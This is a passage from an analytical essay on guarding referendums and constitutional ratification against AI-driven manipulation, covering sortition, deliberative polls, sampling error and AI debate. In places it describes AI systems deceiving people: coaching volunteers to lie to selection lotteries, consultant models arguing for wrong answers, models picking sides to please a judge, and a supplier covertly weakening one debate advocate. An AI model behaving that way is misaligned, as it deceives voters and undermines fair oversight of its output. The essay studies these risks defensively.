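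MaxEntropy also resists manipulation well. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under assumptions like those Flanigan and colleagues made, it limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can. It is less fair to individual volunteers than LEXIMIN, though De Azevedo and Gölz have a variant that can aim for fairer odds. For a vote that somebody has strong reasons to rig, the extra resistance seems worth some unfairness. Larger pools also help, because each extra volunteer reduces what a liar can gain, so sending more invitations is a good first step for an organiser worried about infiltration.

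These proofs make the pessimistic assumption that liars know exactly who else has volunteered. But anyone can guess which groups will be short of volunteers by comparing census data with the pools of earlier assemblies. An AI system could do this for a whole movement and tell each member what to claim about themselves.

The organisers might also cheat, but a public draw is a good check on them. They can first publish an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 possible panels, then pick one with a lottery machine in front of an audience. Volunteers who appear on 60 of the panels know they have a 6% chance of being selected, without having to understand the algorithm. They still can't see whether the organisers chose fair quotas.

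### The luck of the draw

A perfectly honest lottery can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 47% of the population supports the proposal and organisers draw a simple random panel of 100, with no refusals and no quotas. The number of supporters on the panel follows a binomial distribution with an average of 47 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.47 × 0.53), or about 5. A majority of 51 is less than one standard deviation above the average, so it comes up about 24% of the time, before anyone has said a word. A panel can also fail to produce a majority for a proposal that most people support:

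| Panel size | Chance of a majority when 47% support the proposal | Chance of no majority when 53% support it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31% | 46% |
| 100 | 24% | 31% |
| 150 | 21% | 26% |
| 500 | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3% |

The right-hand column is higher for small panels because a tie counts as a defeat. A nationwide vote has no sampling error of this kind. Requiring 60 votes out of 100 would cut the risk of approval by chance to under 1%, but the panel would then reject a proposal with 53% support about nine times in ten.

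These figures describe members' opinions on arrival, which discussion may change. Quotas for traits such as age and education reduce the error to the extent that those traits predict how people will vote. A quota for opinion on the proposal itself would remove most of the error, but opinion is the trait people can most safely lie about. When a decision is close, organisers therefore have to choose between more random error and a greater risk of fraud. A bigger panel reduces both, but it is more expensive and makes it harder to give everyone a chance to speak.

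### Why should everyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to an assembly that nobody has manipulated. The blog post *Lafont* (2020) quotes a dilemma from her earlier work. If an assembly's recommendations count only once the wider public has debated and taken them up, the assembly isn't much of a shortcut, but if they take effect without that debate, they bypass the public. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* summarises her complaint as one about blind deference, in which citizens have to obey randomly selected people without being given reasons they can accept.

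The problem is worse when the assembly works well. Members who have spent four weekends on a constitution may change their minds, and then their views no longer match those of the people they resemble. A voter who opposes the proposal learns that a hundred people much like her now support it, but she hasn't heard what persuaded them.

Defenders of assemblies reply that no large country can get every citizen to endorse every law, so some deference is unavoidable, and what matters is that people use their own judgment about whom to trust and how far. They add that voters needn't trust an assembly blindly, because they can know that its members are ordinary people with no career at stake. They also argue that if most people lack the time to reach an informed view, that is a reason to listen to a group that had the time.

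These replies work well for routine policy but less well for ratification, where the people are usually asked because a founding document needs their own assent. The second reply also depends on voters being able to tell an honest assembly from a captured one, and an attacker who fails to capture an assembly can still flood the country with claims that someone did. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont favors using assemblies to help the public take part over giving them power to decide.

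### Advise, set the question or decide

The most ambitious proposals let assemblies make binding decisions. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with 20 bodies chosen by lot, each responsible for one subject. This is the riskiest arrangement for ratification, because no later vote can correct a binding result caused by a captured briefing team or an unlucky draw.

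An assembly can instead write the question. *Putting the Initiative Back Together*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, proposes that assemblies develop ballot initiatives, and predicts that these would be clearer and more productive than today's. A government that wanted to hide an unpopular clause behind a popular one would then no longer control the wording. But drafting is the kind of open-ended work that Bagg worries about, and the staff who turn members' wishes into legal text could change a good deal in the process. Voters could still reject the result. Two Irish assemblies had this sort of influence over the ballot before Ireland legalised same-sex marriage and abortion.

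An assembly's lightest role is to advise voters before they decide. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, brings together about two dozen voters, chosen by stratified lottery, to study a measure already on the ballot. They question both campaigns and outside experts for several days, then write a short statement that the state prints in the official voters' pamphlet. With so few members, their vote count is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The statement's arguments are more useful because voters can assess them for themselves, which also answers much of Lafont's objection.

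An assembly that advises voters before a referendum is useful only if they pay attention to its advice. Its statement, about a page long, has to compete with chatbots that can talk to voters for hours, and some voters will never read it. If an attacker captures the assembly, the statement becomes an official endorsement of the attacker's side. Even so, the attacker has to capture the assembly or counter its advice, and then still win the referendum. Advising before a public vote therefore looks like the best use of an assembly in ratification, perhaps with a separate assembly to check the wording.

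### Assemblies that decide about AI

Some people now want randomly selected citizens to make decisions about AI itself. AI companies write constitutions, which are documents that set out the values their models should follow. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and public submissions with at least 100,000 signatures.

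The Council would only choose among finished texts, which keeps its task fairly narrow. The weak spot is the three-month briefing its members would get. AI experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would probably help compile and vet them. Companies could therefore help educate the people who judge the companies' submissions. Two-year terms would also give lobbyists time to get to know the members. Shorter terms and briefing materials from people with no submission in the contest would remove much of the danger without changing the basic idea.

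Independent experts to brief an assembly may be hard to find. AI companies have paid for some of the research on AI and democracy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that these companies define the subject in terms of lotteries and deliberation. This is a reason to ask who paid the experts an assembly hears, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

What an assembly is asked to do matters as much as who briefs it. Citizens can spend several weekends deciding how much risk from AI they will accept, and in return for what. They are badly placed to diagnose a sudden system failure, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. Instead, one assembly could set limits on emergency powers in advance, and another could later judge whether officials had kept to them. The second assembly's role would be close to the jury-like oversight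 that Bagg recommends, though it would depend on officials handing over an honest record of what they did.

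## Can a deliberative poll show what people would think without manipulation?

Officials who count a referendum can't see *s*, the Yes share the proposal would have won without manipulation. One way to estimate *s* is to give a random sample of the public balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask what they think. If their considered opinion is far from the referendum result, the approval looks suspect.

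The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). He wanted to improve on ordinary polls, which often record the opinions of people who have had little reason to think about the question. One vote among millions almost never decides the outcome, so most voters sensibly spend their time on other things, but someone in a discussion group of thirteen has more reason to pay attention.

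### How the method works

Organisers survey a stratified random sample of people before telling them anything about the topic. Participants then receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal and has been checked for balance and accuracy by an advisory committee with differing views. They meet, usually over a long weekend, in small, randomly assigned groups with moderators trained not to hint at their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and can send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers. At the end, participants answer the same questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

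An ordinary poll stops after the first survey. Sending people the briefing without holding the meeting would be much cheaper, but *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Members of a deliberative poll never have to agree on recommendations, as a citizens' assembly usually does, and they don't vote by show of hands, so they feel less pressure to follow the group. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, criticizes the format because citizens answer an interactive survey and get no chance to write proposals together. This limitation matters less for ratification, where the text has already been written.

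### America in One Room

The most detailed results come from America in One Room, a deliberative poll at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. Fishkin and his co-authors report that 523 registered voters completed the weekend and 844 people served as controls. They considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. On 26 of these, Republicans and Democrats began on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a 0 to 10 scale. Some of the changes were very large:

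| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

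The control group barely changed. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

Most of these changes didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. The participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and any remaining effect seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. But in October 2020, a year after Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by only 3.8 points among controls, a difference of about 12 points in vote share.

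Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls did, and more of them thought their own opinions were worth listening to. Neither dropouts nor different views of the government's response to COVID-19 seemed to explain the difference. The effect is surprisingly large for one weekend, and somebody should repeat the experiment before building a rule on it. If the effect is real, it makes deliberative polls harder to use for detecting manipulation, because both groups lived through the same campaign, with whatever deception it contained, and still ended up far apart.

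### Replacing the moderator with software

Flying 500 people to Dallas for a deliberative poll is expensive. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy that used video calls and an automated moderator. It had 962 participants in 104 groups, plus 661 people in a control group. The software gives participants 45-second turns, prompts those who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It also asks participants whether they have covered both sides of a proposal before they move on. Participants rated the automated moderator at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators. Unlike some other AI tools, it doesn't draft a common statement for the group.

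Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more open to new nuclear plants, while most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, participants who considered climate important to their vote were more likely to want a Democratic Congress. Among controls, how important they considered climate made hardly any difference. Fishkin and colleagues found no such contrast for crime, which the groups hadn't discussed. This suggests the discussion still affected how participants connected their views on climate with their vote.

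When almost everybody moves in the same direction, the briefing may have pushed them. Participants who started out most opposed to climate action also came to agree more with factual statements about climate change, and people whose beliefs changed more tended to change their policy views more. Learning would produce this pattern, but so could a slanted briefing. In the 2019 poll, participants moved to the right on economic questions and to the left on the other four subjects, which is some reassurance about the method in general but doesn't show whether a particular briefing is fair.

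### Polls about AI

Deliberative polls have also become a popular way to consult the public about AI, sometimes with money or help from AI companies. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents (systems that plan and act for their users). Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

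These results suit companies that want to sell agents with an approval button, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing, and some of them also answered participants' questions. A government sponsoring a poll on its own constitutional amendment would have a much stronger interest in the outcome, so it shouldn't choose who checks the briefing.

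Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that an earlier poll in Meta's series, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants across Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Other polls have been much smaller. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law regulating algorithms that make decisions about people, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Samples of that size can help identify what worries people about a law, but they are far too small to check a close referendum.

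### How big must the gap be?

Suppose the emergency-powers proposal wins 51.5% in the referendum, while 47% of a deliberative poll of 500 people support it. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share who support the proposal and *n* is the number of people. With *p* = 0.47 and *n* = 500, the margin is 4.4 points. Because the referendum is a full count, the margin on the gap between the poll and the vote is also 4.4 points. The 4.5-point gap is only just large enough to count as more than chance.

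By the luck of the draw, another sample of 500 could easily miss it. The next table gives the chance that a poll would find a gap larger than its margin of error:

| People in the poll | Margin of error (points) | Chance of detecting a 4.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 | 25% |
| 500 | 4.4 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 98% |

Real margins of error are wider than the formula for a simple random sample suggests. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults, gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points, while the formula gives 2.8. The survey's response rate was 7.9%, and no margin of error accounts for possible differences between people who respond and people who don't.

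Group discussion can also widen the margin of error, because people in the same group hear the same arguments and may influence one another. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*), where *g* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike its members' final answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 13 and a *ρ* of 0.05, chosen for illustration, the margin for 500 people rises from 4.4 points to 5.5. The 4.5-point gap would then be too small to rule out chance.

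With automated moderation, a deliberative poll of 2,000 people no longer needs 2,000 hotel rooms and 150 trained moderators. This makes larger samples more practical, but they reduce only sampling error.

### Why a gap doesn't prove manipulation

The referendum result is *s* + *m*, where *m* is the change that manipulation made. The deliberative poll also starts from *s*, but four other things can move it:

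- *c*, the effect of manipulation that participants bring with them and keep
- *h*, the honest change that comes from learning and discussion
- *b*, the effect of a biased briefing
- *e*, sampling error

The gap between the vote and the poll is therefore:

gap = *m* − (*c* + *h* + *b* + *e*)

Investigators can measure the gap, but they don't know any of the five quantities on the right. Suppose nobody manipulated the referendum, and deliberation persuaded 4.5% of people, on balance, to turn against the proposal. The gap would be 4.5 points, the same as if manipulation had added 4.5 points to the vote and deliberation had changed nothing. In Dallas, support within a party sometimes changed by 20 to 40 points, so honest learning could easily hide a manipulation effect of the few points that decide a close referendum, or be mistaken for one.

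A sample recruited after months of AI persuasion creates the opposite problem. If manipulation added 4.5 points and the participants arrive with the same false beliefs as everyone else, the gap can be zero. Deliberation should remove some of those beliefs, especially if they come from a well-known fake recording that the briefing can address. It is less likely to correct a false claim that a chatbot made privately to one voter, because the people who wrote the briefing never saw it. The participant would have to mention the claim, and someone in the room would have to know it was false.

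Another limit is that even a perfect deliberative poll would estimate considered opinion, not *s*, which defines a false approval. The poll estimates what voters would think if they spent a weekend questioning experts, and most wouldn't do that even in an honest campaign. It can still show that the proposal looks worse on closer study, which is worth knowing, but people are entitled to vote without studying.

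Organisers can get better evidence of manipulation by asking why people changed their minds. Suppose a fake recording has convinced many voters that the opposition plans a coup. Both surveys could ask whether the recording is genuine. If support for emergency powers falls mainly among people who stop believing the recording, deception probably produced some of that support. The climate researchers similarly checked whether changes in belief went with changes in policy views.

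Another option is to run one deliberative poll before the campaign and a second, with new participants and the same basic briefing, just before the vote. If the two groups' final opinions differ, the campaign probably had an effect that deliberation didn't remove. But that effect could come from honest new arguments. Comparing two samples of 500 also raises the margin of error to about 6.2 points.

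### Publish, delay or override?

The mildest use of a deliberative poll is to publish its result before the vote, along with the arguments that participants found persuasive, and let voters decide what to make of it. A sample of identified people also provides some protection against a fabricated consensus. Governing's *Safeguarding Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* cites a US consultation on internet regulation in which nearly 18 million of 22 million public comments were fabricated. The article recommends verified, representative samples instead, though its two authors run organisations that conduct such consultations. One of these organisations, the Program for Public Consultation, recruited people for its AI survey through opt-in online panels, which AI respondents like Westwood's might also join.

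Publishing a deliberative poll's results may not change many votes. Fishkin and colleagues warn that on highly polarised issues, merely telling people about others' deliberations may have little effect or even backfire. But publishing the results does little harm if the poll is wrong, because voters can ignore them.

A stronger rule would delay ratification when the gap is large, for example when the sample rejects an approved proposal and its Yes share is more than ten points below the referendum's. A ten-point gap is well beyond the sampling error for 500 people, but honest learning can also produce one, so the rule would delay some proposals approved without manipulation. Opponents who expected to lose the referendum would also have a reason to slant the briefing or influence the participants, because a few hundred people could delay a national decision. A large gap should therefore lead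 to an investigation into what voters believed and where they learned it, without presuming manipulation.

The strongest rule would let the sample's considered opinion override the vote. Lafont's objection to blind deference is especially strong here, because 500 strangers would overrule people outside the sample who had voted and won.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that everyone had a chance of being selected, and that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions. They add that a good random sample is likely to be more representative than the voters in a low-turnout referendum. This is a reasonable defence of deliberative polls as advice, and Fishkin and colleagues treat the results as a recommendation, but it doesn't justify using a poll to override a vote. If a constitution needs the people's consent, a prediction that they would refuse or agree after more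 thought can't replace their actual answer in a referendum.

Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. The automated platform can in theory handle any number of groups, which makes the idea more practical now. Participants would cast their own votes, so nobody would have to accept a sample's opinion in place of their own. But the same briefing and moderating program would then reach millions of voters, and anyone who wanted to manipulate the referendum would try to control both.

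## Do opposing AI advocates help people judge better?

Assemblies and deliberative polls both depend on a briefing that somebody could slant. Organisers could assign two equally capable AI systems to act as advocates for opposite sides of the question, rather than look for a neutral author. Each advocate would answer the other's points in front of the people who have to decide. Voters in a referendum could read the same exchange.

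Paying for an AI advocate on each side might also help a poorly funded campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than even elite human debaters, so a No campaign that relies on volunteers would be at a disadvantage against a government with a good model. Funding both advocates would remove that disadvantage, at least in the official debate.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting

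*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate for a different purpose, to help people supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each system only for winning. Irving and colleagues assume that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this assumption as something to test in each setting.

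One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why the assumption is plausible. Suppose one AI gives a false total for the primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but if the total is wrong, the count for the lower or upper half must be wrong too. The opponent says which half, the first AI has to defend that smaller count, and they divide the range again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A dispute over what emergency powers cost during the last flood could narrow the same way, from the national total to one ministry and then to one contract.

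Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of AI debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a political advocate can invent evidence.

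The original proposal also let both systems choose their answers, and even agree, so that neither had to defend something false. In a referendum, the organisers would assign the sides, as in a courtroom, so one advocate might have to defend a bad case.

### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Later experiments went better, especially when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge.

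Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed for one answer. The consultant defends the right answer only about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran 448 sessions of each kind with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing how well homemade and surgical masks work. GPT-4o played all the advocates, with scientific sources to cite, and participants could question it between rounds.

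| Prior belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy in the mainstream group, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

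In the consultancy sessions, where participants heard from a single adviser, about half of those who began with the right answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultants who argued for the right answer corrected 75% of the people who had started out wrong. In debates, the correction rate ranged from about 33% among people who had been very confident to about 62% among those who had been unsure. An honest, well-informed adviser may therefore do more good than a debate. Debate protects against dishonest advice when nobody can be certain that the adviser is honest, which is the normal situation in a contested referendum.

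*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw or took part in an AI exchange, and chose again. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although participants felt more confident.

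The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it sounds. Participants started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. The gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers among 92 people. The debate and consultancy groups also started ten points apart, which makes their gains hard to compare.

Groups did better when Carro and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers as if small groups had voted. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% under simple majority voting. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. A referendum could not adopt weighted voting, because the most confident people's votes would count most and an attacker would then try to make supporters overconfident. But simple voting gained almost as much, and people who discussed the debate together afterwards became no more accurate.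 This is a modest argument for an assembly to vote privately soon after the debate.

The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, and voters who read the same exchange don't, so 57.6% accuracy doesn't imply that the majority of a large electorate would almost certainly be right. An average of 57.6% could mean that 80% of readers get one question right and only 35% get another right, and the majority would then be wrong on the second question however many people voted.

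Judges can also respond to style instead of substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 369 people, rhetorical style alone moved verdicts by about 8.6 points.

Some people want AI to do the judging as well. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports on a Portland software engineer's AI juries, which assess ballot measures and are inspired by Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Reviews. Carro and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because debate significantly helped some AI judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not others. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. Forcing the panel to agree made it less accurate. Such a panel provides much less independent judgment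 than its size suggests.

### When the question has no right answer

All of these experiments used questions with known correct answers, but only some of the questions in a vote on emergency powers have them. Whether the current law lapses after thirty days is a matter of fact, and a debate should settle it quickly. Whether this government would abuse a longer period is a prediction, so the advocates can only compare evidence. How much risk of abuse to accept in return for a faster response to floods is a question of values, and voters who agree on all the facts can still vote differently.

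Irving and colleagues wrote that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If one advocate opens with a false statement that the listener already believes, the other may never change the listener's mind.

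Even so, an opposing advocate can help on a question of values without proving anyone wrong, by supplying true facts that a one-sided chatbot leaves out. Both advocates also argue openly for a side, so neither can pass for a neutral guide. These seem better reasons for using debate in ratification than the accuracy figures are.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They recorded which side each of four models initially took on 145 questions. When a model could then choose which side to argue, it tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality over its initial side. This is a good reason to assign sides in debates before a vote, because if both advocates argued for the side that suited the voter, she would not hear the opposing case. Models were more persuasive when they argued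 for their initial side, though arguments for the other side were rated higher in quality in a separate comparison. The judge in the debates was another AI model, so these results point to possible problems but don't show how people would react.

### Tests with political chatbots

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which voters hear two AI advocates argue a real ballot question. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, each participant talked to only one chatbot, so the results can't show whether two equally strong advocates would leave voters better informed.

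The closest tests on real ballot measures used a single neutral chatbot. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked with one of six AI models about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and their views shifted much as the poll participants' had. Neutral chatbots may therefore be good enough when nobody is trying to corrupt them. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results show how much that condition matters.

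Other researchers have had chatbots argue against the user. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted an opposing chatbot less than other chatbots and rated the conversation as worse, but they changed their opinions more, including in later discussions with other people. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people who defended their own side against an AI opponent softened their position and thought better of those who disagreed with them, but their general feelings towards opponents slipped back noticeably between sessions. Effects on policy views may last longer. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and that the effect was still there a month later.

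Making voters less sure of their opinions does not necessarily improve their judgment. If 53% of voters have good reasons to oppose longer emergency powers, a chatbot that makes some of them less sure helps the Yes campaign. An experiment on AI advocates would need to measure other things, such as whether voters can state the best argument on each side, and whether a deceptive chatbot moves them less after they have heard a debate. CivicChats, a University of Chicago chatbot for discussing ballot measures, could provide part of this evidence. The university's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes a mode that argues against the user's position and another that asks what would change the user's mind. A study comparing the chatbot's modes with non-chatbot alternatives is under way.

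### How to run a fair debate

A fixed transcript is safer than a live chatbot. Both campaigns could inspect it before publication, outsiders could check every claim, and nobody could secretly give different arguments to different voters. Readers would lose the chance to ask questions, which Rahman and colleagues' participants had. But most of Carro and colleagues' participants only read a debate, and they still improved. An assembly could read the transcript first and then question the advocates in open session.

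Equal length is easy to enforce. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, mainly to hold people's attention, but a limit also prevents either side from winning by number of claims. The limit slightly favours accusations, because a careful answer to a five-word claim like "the government will cancel elections" takes fifty words. Giving both sides the same extra space for rebuttals would help.

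Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that when debaters took turns, the second had a significant advantage because it could answer the latest argument and also had the last word. The remedy is to have both advocates write each round at the same time, without seeing each other's new text, and to show each side first to half of the readers. Their 2026 experiments used simultaneous rounds for this reason.

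It is harder to tell whether the two advocates are equally persuasive, because the side with the better case ought to do better. Organisers can find out by making the models swap sides in front of test audiences. Suppose 55% of readers support the proposal when model A argues Yes and model B argues No, and 47% do when they swap. The advantage that comes from the model and not from the case is half the difference:

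*d* = (55 − 47) ÷ 2 = 4 points

With 1,000 readers in each group, the margin of error on *d* is about 2.2 points, so this mismatch is probably real. A four-point advantage would be enough to pass a proposal with 47% support if every voter read the first version, but it would add less than half a point if only one voter in ten did. The more people an official debate reaches, the more carefully organisers have to match the advocates.

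Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing candidates, despite identical instructions to stay factual. The Spokesman-Review adds that an AI tool checked the claims, so some of the difference could come from the checker. For a vote, people chosen by both campaigns should check the transcript, and each factual claim should link to a source that readers can open.

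The penalty for lying also has to differ from the one in the original debate game. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, a rule that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped. In a referendum, that rule would let a saboteur defeat a proposal by making its advocate tell an obvious lie. It makes more sense to strike out the false claim and publish the correction next to it.

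Each campaign should write the instructions for its own AI advocate. If the government briefs both advocates, it can give the No side a weak case that still looks respectable in the transcript. When several No campaigns compete and the proposal is the government's own, someone other than the government has to choose between them or make them share the slot. The instructions should be public. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label alone had little effect, but telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent and showing them its exact instructions made it less persuasive.

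A two-sided debate can also hide a third option. Many voters might prefer emergency powers that last sixty days and end early if parliament objects, yet neither the Yes nor the No advocate has much reason to mention that option. A third advocate could argue for sending the proposal back to its drafters, but if all three get equal time, Yes gets a third of the debate and its two opponents get the rest. Holding a separate exchange for each pair of options avoids this but produces three transcripts instead of one. When the ballot offers only Yes and No, a simpler approach is to ask both advocates "What happens if this is rejected?", so that voters at least learn whether a better draft is likely.

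None of this helps people who never read the debate. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the chatbot election experiments, similarly calls getting people to engage with persuasive chatbots a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). An assembly, whose members are paid to spend time reading the transcript, is therefore a better place to start than a national website.

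### When one company supplies both sides

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o on both sides, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Using the same model for both sides is sensible in an experiment because it keeps the debaters equally capable, but in a real vote it would give one company influence over everything either side says.

Suppose the amendment limits how AI companies can use citizens' data. The company could covertly rig the debate by making the advocate for the limits slightly weaker, which would be hard to notice, or by having two competent advocates both leave out the point that worries the company most. Nobody in the debate would have reason to complain, because each advocate would be answering what the other had said.

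The slant can also be unintentional. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models played Republicans and Democrats in debates, and the Republican characters generally shifted their attitudes more. The researchers suggest that the models lean towards Democratic views, perhaps because of their training data. An advocate that keeps drifting towards its opponent's position represents its own side poorly, even if its supplier wanted it to be fair.

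Swapping sides doesn't reveal a slant that both models share. If both argue Yes better than they argue No, support for the proposal will be too high in both versions, and *d* can still be zero. A proposal with a good case could produce the same result. Using models from two companies offers some protection, but companies often train on similar material, so their models may share a slant. *DeliberationBench* found no significant differences between its six models in how they moved people's views, which could mean that all six were fair or all leaned the same way.

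The best check is probably to give each campaign's staff the right to replace any argument in its AI advocate's text with their own, and to add points the AI left out. This would cost little, and a campaign knows its own case well enough to notice a missing argument. Campaigns should also be free to choose different suppliers, with the swap test to catch a large mismatch. Models that anyone can download and run would let outsiders repeat the debate and see whether the published version was unusually weak on one side.

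Even a fair system can lose people's trust if a campaign attacks its supplier. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were first told in a short message that it was biased against their party. A campaign that expects to lose the official debate could make the same accusation against both advocates if one company supplies them. The accusation is harder to make if each campaign has chosen its own supplier and approved its own text.

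## Do waiting periods and second votes let manipulated opinion fade?

A waiting period works even on voters who read nothing, provided that opinions produced by manipulation fade and the decision comes late enough for that to happen. A briefing or a debate can correct what a manipulator told voters only if they read it.

Constitutions and election laws slow decisions down in several ways. Some ban campaigning in the last day or two before a vote, a rule known as campaign silence. Some set a minimum campaign length to prevent snap votes. In Australia, for example, a referendum on a constitutional amendment normally comes at least two months after both houses of parliament pass it. Some delay the date when new rules take effect after a vote. Others require voters or legislators to confirm an earlier decision in a second vote, which in some countries can happen only after an election.

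### How fast AI persuasion fades

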